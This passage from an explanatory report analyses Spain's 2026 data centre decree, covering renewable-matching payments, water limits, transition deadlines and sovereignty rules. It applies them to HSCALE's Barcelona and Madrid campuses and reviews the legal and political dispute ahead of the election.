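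The water limit, which applies after one year, is 100 litres for each megawatt-hour that the servers use. A European labelling scheme, expected in August 2027, should replace both interim limits. Data centres will then need the top rating for water, and the ministry will set energy standards that vary with the local climate.

Sites with more than 500 kW of computing power also have to report their efficiency and sustainability every year, and the ministry will publish the data. Under the August draft, the ministry would publish each operator's data separately. If the final decree works the same way, HSCALE may have to disclose roughly how much electricity its campus uses, which would give outsiders a much better idea of its size. A site that opens in 2027 would have its first year of figures in 2028.

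Data centres that miss the renewable targets can instead pay up to €25 per MWh for additionality and €16 per MWh for hourly matching. The system operator calculates the shortfall, and the grid companies send provisional monthly bills. The annual totals become final by 31 March of the following year.

The legal basis for the payments and penalties is somewhat uncertain. Spanish penalties need a basis in a law, and BOE sin paja reports that Royal Decree-law 41/2026, approved on the same day, provides one. The official title in BOE's *Real Decreto-ley 41/2026, de 20 de noviembre* (2026) mentions only emissions trading, but a decree-law can include provisions on unrelated subjects, so the title doesn't disprove the report. If the penalties depend on this decree-law, a standing committee of Congress must confirm it within 30 days, because parliament is dissolved.

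### What a 50 MW campus would need

A campus with 50 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.2 draws 54 MW at 90% use. To meet the hourly rule without paying, it needs renewable power for 80% of that, or about 43 MW, in every hour, including at night.

A contract with a large solar plant would cover only a small part of the campus's demand. A 60 MW plant that runs at 20% of its capacity on average, counting nights and cloudy days, would generate about 105,000 MWh a year. The campus uses 473,000 MWh, so even over a whole year the plant would cover only 22% of demand.

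The campus could instead contract for 216 MW of solar, which would generate 80% of its yearly use, but it would still fail the hourly test every night. If the solar plant met the campus's full 43 MW demand for eight hours a day, batteries would have to meet it for the other 16, which would take about 690 MWh of storage. At an assumed €150 per kWh, the batteries would cost €104 million, about 12% of HSCALE's announced capex. The actual cost would be higher because batteries lose some energy and winter days are short.

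Wind helps because it also blows at night. A 150 MW wind farm averaging 30% of its capacity, together with the original 60 MW of solar, would generate slightly more over the year than the campus uses. But on a still night the two plants might produce almost nothing. In practice, a data centre would probably buy from many wind, solar and hydroelectric plants in different parts of Spain, and add some storage.

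The campus could also pay. If it had no qualifying renewable power, and the payments applied to the whole 80% at the maximum rates, it would owe about €9.5 million a year for additionality and €6.1 million for hourly matching. The total of €15.5 million is about €26 per kW-month of IT load, roughly a fifth of Merlin's starting rent at Arasur 02. It would raise the wholesale cost of the electricity by about three quarters, at the early 2026 price of €44 per MWh.

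The 60 MW solar plant would reduce the bill to about €11 million. Batteries are harder to justify on these numbers. The €104 million of batteries would cost €11.4 million a year, spread over 15 years at 7% interest. Using them to cover the nights would save at most €4 million of that in hourly payments. The rest would have to come from storing electricity when it is cheap and using it when it is expensive.

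At these rates, many companies might sign contracts for new wind and solar power and pay for the nights they can't cover. The hourly rule would work partly as a tax on constant demand, which is a serious cost but not a physical limit on how many data centres Spain can connect.

HSCALE's contract presumably determines who would make these payments, which didn't exist when HSCALE signed it. Tenants normally pay for electricity, but the parties may disagree about whether the payments are an energy cost or a cost of owning the building. If HSCALE had to pay the maximum itself, it would lose about $18 million a year, or 27% of the annual rent on a $1 billion contract spread evenly over 15 years.

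### How the transition applies to BCN1

The decree took effect on 22 November 2026, according to hoyECO's *Los grandes centros de datos tendrán que gastar menos agua y energía* (2026). Developers with a permit but no connection have six months, until about 22 May 2027, to show that they meet the requirements. Under the August draft, a developer that missed this deadline would have lost both the permit and the financial guarantee behind it, although it could have withdrawn before then by giving up the permit.

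BCN1 probably belongs in this group, because HSCALE describes its power as secured and its first building isn't known to be open. If the campus already had a live connection on 22 November, most of the new rules may not apply to it. HSCALE could also have connected the first building while most of the permitted power remained unused, in which case it is unclear whether the later buildings would count as connected.

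If the rules do apply, HSCALE can probably use the five-year transition. Data centres that use it are subject to "priority disconnection", meaning that the grid operator can cut them off before other customers when the system is under strain. El Español's *El Gobierno mantiene el pulso a los centros de datos* (2026) described this automatic disconnection as the most striking change in the October draft.

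To qualify, a site must be operating by December 2030. The requirements become stricter from 2029, and the transition ends in November 2031, five years after the decree's approval. BCN1 could therefore open in 2027 and have more than four years to arrange its renewable supply. Its customer would have to accept a higher risk of power cuts during that time.

Data centres have batteries and generators for power cuts, so a disconnection wouldn't normally stop the servers. But each disconnection would burn fuel and add wear to equipment, and a second fault during one would be much more dangerous. If HSCALE has promised its customer a level of availability, the contract should make clear whether a compulsory disconnection counts against that commitment.

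BCN1's planned PUE of 1.2 is within the interim limit. Sites that connect before 2029 don't move to the general efficiency rules until January 2032, so the campus seems unlikely to breach energy efficiency rules for several years.

The water limit could be harder to meet, depending on the cooling system. At 90% use, 50 MW of servers would consume 394,000 MWh a year, for which the limit would allow about 39 million litres of water. Chillers that don't evaporate water should use less than that. Evaporative chillers that needed one litre per kilowatt-hour would use ten times the limit, and HSCALE would have to replace or modify them.

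### How it applies to MAD1

MAD1 has less time, because HSCALE was still applying for power there in September. Developers with pending applications have three months, until about 22 February 2027, to show that they meet the requirements. If HSCALE obtained a permit for either half of the site's power before the decree took effect, the deadline for that half would be in May.

At this stage HSCALE would mostly be submitting promises. BOE sin paja describes the paperwork as commitments and "responsible declarations", which are signed statements that the authorities can check later. By February HSCALE needs a plan it is willing to sign, but it doesn't need to have finished building a solar farm. Its sister company Aquila Clean Energy could help with the plan.

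The planned direct connection to a solar farm would count as power generated on site, but it would meet little of MAD1's need for renewable power. With all 192 MW of servers at 90% use and a PUE of 1.2, the campus would draw about 207 MW, of which 166 MW would have to be renewable every hour.

MAD1's long construction schedule is a bigger problem. If the first phase opens in the third quarter of 2028 and the others follow every three to six months, five to ten of the 16 phases will be open by the end of 2030. If the deadline applies to each phase separately, the rest would have to meet the full renewable rule from the day they open. If it applies to the whole campus, opening the first phase in time might be enough.

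It is also unclear whether the age limit for renewable plants is measured from when the campus first opens or from when each phase opens. If it is measured from each phase, a plant that joins the grid in 2026 would be new enough for a phase that opens in 2028 but too old for one that opens in 2034, so HSCALE would have to keep adding new plants as it built more phases.

The decree makes MAD1 a less likely site for the September contract. MAD1's power application must now meet extra conditions, and a developer that had promised to supply a customer with capacity in 2027 would have very little time to meet them.

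### A London operator and an American tenant

The August draft required a data centre's operator to be established in the EU, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno plantea impulsar los centros de datos sostenibles, eficientes y soberanos* (2026). HSCALE is based in London, outside the EU, but it could probably meet this requirement by operating the campus through a Spanish subsidiary, as foreign developers usually do. Under EU law, a company formed in Spain with its registered office there is established in the EU even if a foreign company owns it.

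A rule requiring European control would have been much harder for HSCALE to meet. Its majority owner, Bain Capital, is American, so setting up a Spanish subsidiary would not make the business European-controlled. According to El Periódico de la Energía, the ministry's summary of the final decree describes safeguards for particular computer systems, not a ban on foreign owners. However, BOE sin paja warns that projects without "European control" will find it harder to get grid access.

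These safeguards apply to systems in the "high" category of Spain's National Security Framework, the security rules for public-sector computing. A failure in one of these systems could do very serious harm, for example to health, tax, energy or transport services. Their hosts must keep the most sensitive data in the European Economic Area, have the necessary staff and equipment in the EU, and control access from other countries during maintenance and support. Existing hosts have 12 months to adapt.

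If HSCALE hosted such systems, it couldn't freely run the campus from London. If an engineer there logged in to adjust the cooling, that could count as access from a third country. HSCALE could deal with this by keeping a control room in Spain or elsewhere in the EU.

Early reports left it unclear which data the rules covered. El Español's *El Gobierno exigirá que el 80% del consumo energético de los centros* (2026) reported in August that operators would have to keep "the centre's data" in the EU, which could mean everything that customers store there. The ministry's note a day later covered only data about the centre's operation, such as maintenance and access records. The final rules instead cover the contents of high-category systems, including copies and backups.

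The final rules should change little for most of what an American cloud company does in Spain. A retailer's website or a model-training run isn't a high-category public system, so the company can store data from either wherever its other obligations allow.

A company that wants Spanish hospitals or tax offices as customers has a harder task, because the decree requires protection against foreign authorities' demands for data. Storing the data in Barcelona is not enough if the provider is American. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can order an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad. A provider could let the customer hold the only encryption keys, or put a separate European company in charge of the service. The large American providers already sell similar products, though critics doubt that a subsidiary can refuse an order addressed to its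 parent.

HSCALE can't see what its tenant's servers contain. If HSCALE has to sign the declaration as landlord, it will need the tenant to promise either to keep high-category systems out of the building or to follow the rules. Such a lease clause would be fairly ordinary, and companies would probably renegotiate some contracts they signed before November to add it.

### The dispute over data centre growth

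The government argues that unrestricted growth in data centres would raise everyone's electricity prices. They use almost the same amount of power day and night, so without new renewable plants they would increase the use of gas. Gas is often the most expensive fuel in the market and sets the price for all buyers. Europa Press' *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026) reports that the government expects the decree to prevent a €5 billion rise in electricity bills.

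Qué!'s *Real decreto de centros de datos* (2026) gives the €5 billion as a yearly figure. Spain uses very roughly 250 million MWh of electricity a year, so this would be about €20 per MWh, close to half the average wholesale price in early 2026. That seems high for the 4 GW of demand the government expects by 2030, though the direction of the effect is much less doubtful than its size. The figure would be easier to believe if developers built most of the 15 GW they have permits for, but few people expect that.

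The government also argues that European institutions depend too heavily on foreign companies. According to BOE sin paja, companies from outside the EU control more than 80% of cloud services and 90% of European data. This argument supports the rules on sensitive systems but has little to do with how much renewable power a data centre buys.

Rodríguez Rodríguez objects that the draft treated data centres worse than other businesses with the same pattern of demand. A chemical plant that runs all night also needs gas power when the wind drops, but it does not have to match its consumption hour by hour. The government can reply that a factory switching from gas to electricity cuts its own emissions, while a new data centre usually replaces no fossil fuel. Those are reasonable grounds for treating them differently, but they also apply to any new factory, and the decree covers only data centres.

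The objection about the queue is stronger. If the problem is that developers hold 11 GW they won't use, the charge on unused permits addresses it, whereas hourly matching costs the most for the data centres that do get built. The government might answer that strict conditions also discourage speculators, and that it is expanding the grid. Quintanilla (2026), in *El Gobierno decide mantener las exigencias energéticas a los centros de datos*, reports that the same cabinet meeting approved €17 billion of grid investment.

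Data centre companies say the decree will drive investment away. Their association, Spain DC, calls it a "de facto ban" and is taking it to court, according to Qué!'s *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026). Economía Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026) estimates that €67 billion of investment is at risk. The developer Quetta has threatened to move €320 million to Portugal, according to Economía Digital's *Los centros de datos, en vilo ante el Consejo de Ministros* (2026).

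At Merlin's cost of about €11 million per MW, €67 billion would pay for 6,100 MW of data centres, more than twice the 2,500 MW of computing capacity in Spain's AI strategy for 2030, so the figure may include servers or projects that would never have found customers. Quetta's threat is smaller but more believable, because Portugal is in the same electricity market and a developer can serve some of the same customers from there.

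"De facto ban" also seems too strong for the final version. A 50 MW campus could pay about €15.5 million a year instead of meeting the renewable rule, and the transition gives it time to find a cheaper solution. The industry dislikes that choice as well. In El Español's *El sector de los centros de datos rechaza el remozado 'decretazo'* (2026), a response to the October draft, companies complained that the government was letting them choose the rope to hang themselves with. Being first in line for disconnection is a commercial handicap for a cloud company that sells reliability.

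The industry's complaint about changing the rules for existing permits deserves more sympathy. A developer may have bought land and ordered transformers relying on a permit without these conditions. Rodríguez Rodríguez expected lawsuits over this. The government can argue that many of these permits are speculative and that exempting all 15 GW would leave the decree with almost nothing to regulate, but that doesn't help a developer who was already building.

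Renewable energy associations and electricity distributors also opposed the draft, even though it should have increased demand for new renewable plants. Fundación Renovables, a foundation that promotes renewable energy, was more supportive. Its *Alegaciones al proyecto del Real Decreto* (2026) proposed changes intended to make the decree effective and ambitious.

Madrid and Aragón have announced legal challenges of their own. Both regional governments have a lot to lose, because Madrid is Spain's largest data centre market and Aragón hosts Amazon's Spanish cloud region. They could argue that the decree interferes with their powers over planning and industry. The national government would answer that the constitution makes it responsible for the basic rules of the energy system, and that these clearly include rules on access to a shared grid. The national government seems to have the better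 argument on that question, but the regions could still win on other grounds, such as procedure or the treatment of existing permits.

The Council of State's opinion on the decree may help the challengers. The council is the government's highest advisory body, and ministers must consult it on regulations like this one but don't have to follow its advice. El Español's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026) refers to more than ten points on which the decree conflicted with the council's opinion. The number alone doesn't show whether the disagreements concerned drafting or the core of the decree. A court isn't bound by the opinion either, but a lawyer challenging the decree would quote it.

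The industry also plans to ask the courts to suspend the decree while they decide the case, according to El Español's *El sector mantiene el rechazo al decreto de los centros de datos* (2026). Spanish courts can do this if waiting would make a later victory pointless. The renewable payments are a weak argument for suspension because the state can refund money. A developer that would lose its permit in May has a much stronger argument, because somebody else could be using the capacity by the time it won.

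In Catalonia, campaigners against large data centres object to how much power and water they use. At BCN1, a full 50 MW campus would use 473,000 MWh a year, as much electricity as about 135,000 homes, assuming 3,500 kWh each, and employ few people. The decree would affect only where that electricity came from, not how much the campus used, and Alvy's summary suggests that plants anywhere in Spain would count. The solar panels and power lines for a data centre near Barcelona might therefore end up in another region, whose residents would have their own objections.

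The concern about water is easier to answer if operators comply with their limits. BCN1's limit of 39 million litres a year is about what 1,100 people use at home, at 100 litres a day each. That is small for a metropolitan area but not negligible during a drought. A yearly limit allows a site to use most of its water in summer, when reservoirs are lowest. The campaigners could reasonably ask for a separate summer limit, or for data centres to use recycled water.

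HSCALE and other developers would reply that people will use cloud and AI services wherever the servers are. A data centre in Spain can run on solar and wind power, while one in a country with more coal would pollute more. This is a good argument for building in Spain, but it depends on the new renewable plants being built. Supporters of the decree can also use this argument.

### What the election could change

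The government approved the decree nine days before the general election of 29 November. The main opposition party, the conservative People's Party (PP), had announced that it would repeal the decree. The decree stays in force after the election unless a new government repeals it or a court suspends it.

A government led by the PP could repeal the decree without a parliamentary vote, because it is only a regulation. But the March decree-law would still require the government to set standards for data centres. A PP government could set looser ones, for example by replacing hourly matching with yearly matching or by exempting existing permits. To remove the requirement altogether, it would need the votes in parliament to pass a new law or decree-law. A government led by the Socialists, who approved the decree, would presumably keep it and defend it in court.

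Some obligations would remain in either case. EU rules already require large data centres to report their efficiency, and the European label doesn't depend on Spanish politics. The charge on unused permits also has the force of law, so repealing the November decree wouldn't remove it.

For HSCALE, the timing could matter as much as the result. After the election of July 2023, parliament took almost four months to choose a prime minister. A similar delay would put a new government in office in late March 2027, after the February deadline for pending applications and before the May deadline for permits without a connection. HSCALE would then have to commit to the new rules at MAD1 before knowing whether they would last, but it might know before having to commit at BCN1.

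Waiting for the decree to be repealed would be risky at either site. If HSCALE does nothing and the decree survives, it could lose a permit that has taken years to obtain. Signing contracts for new renewable power would give it electricity that its customer can use even if the decree is repealed. Preparing to comply is therefore the cautious choice, especially because HSCALE has promised to deliver capacity in 2027.
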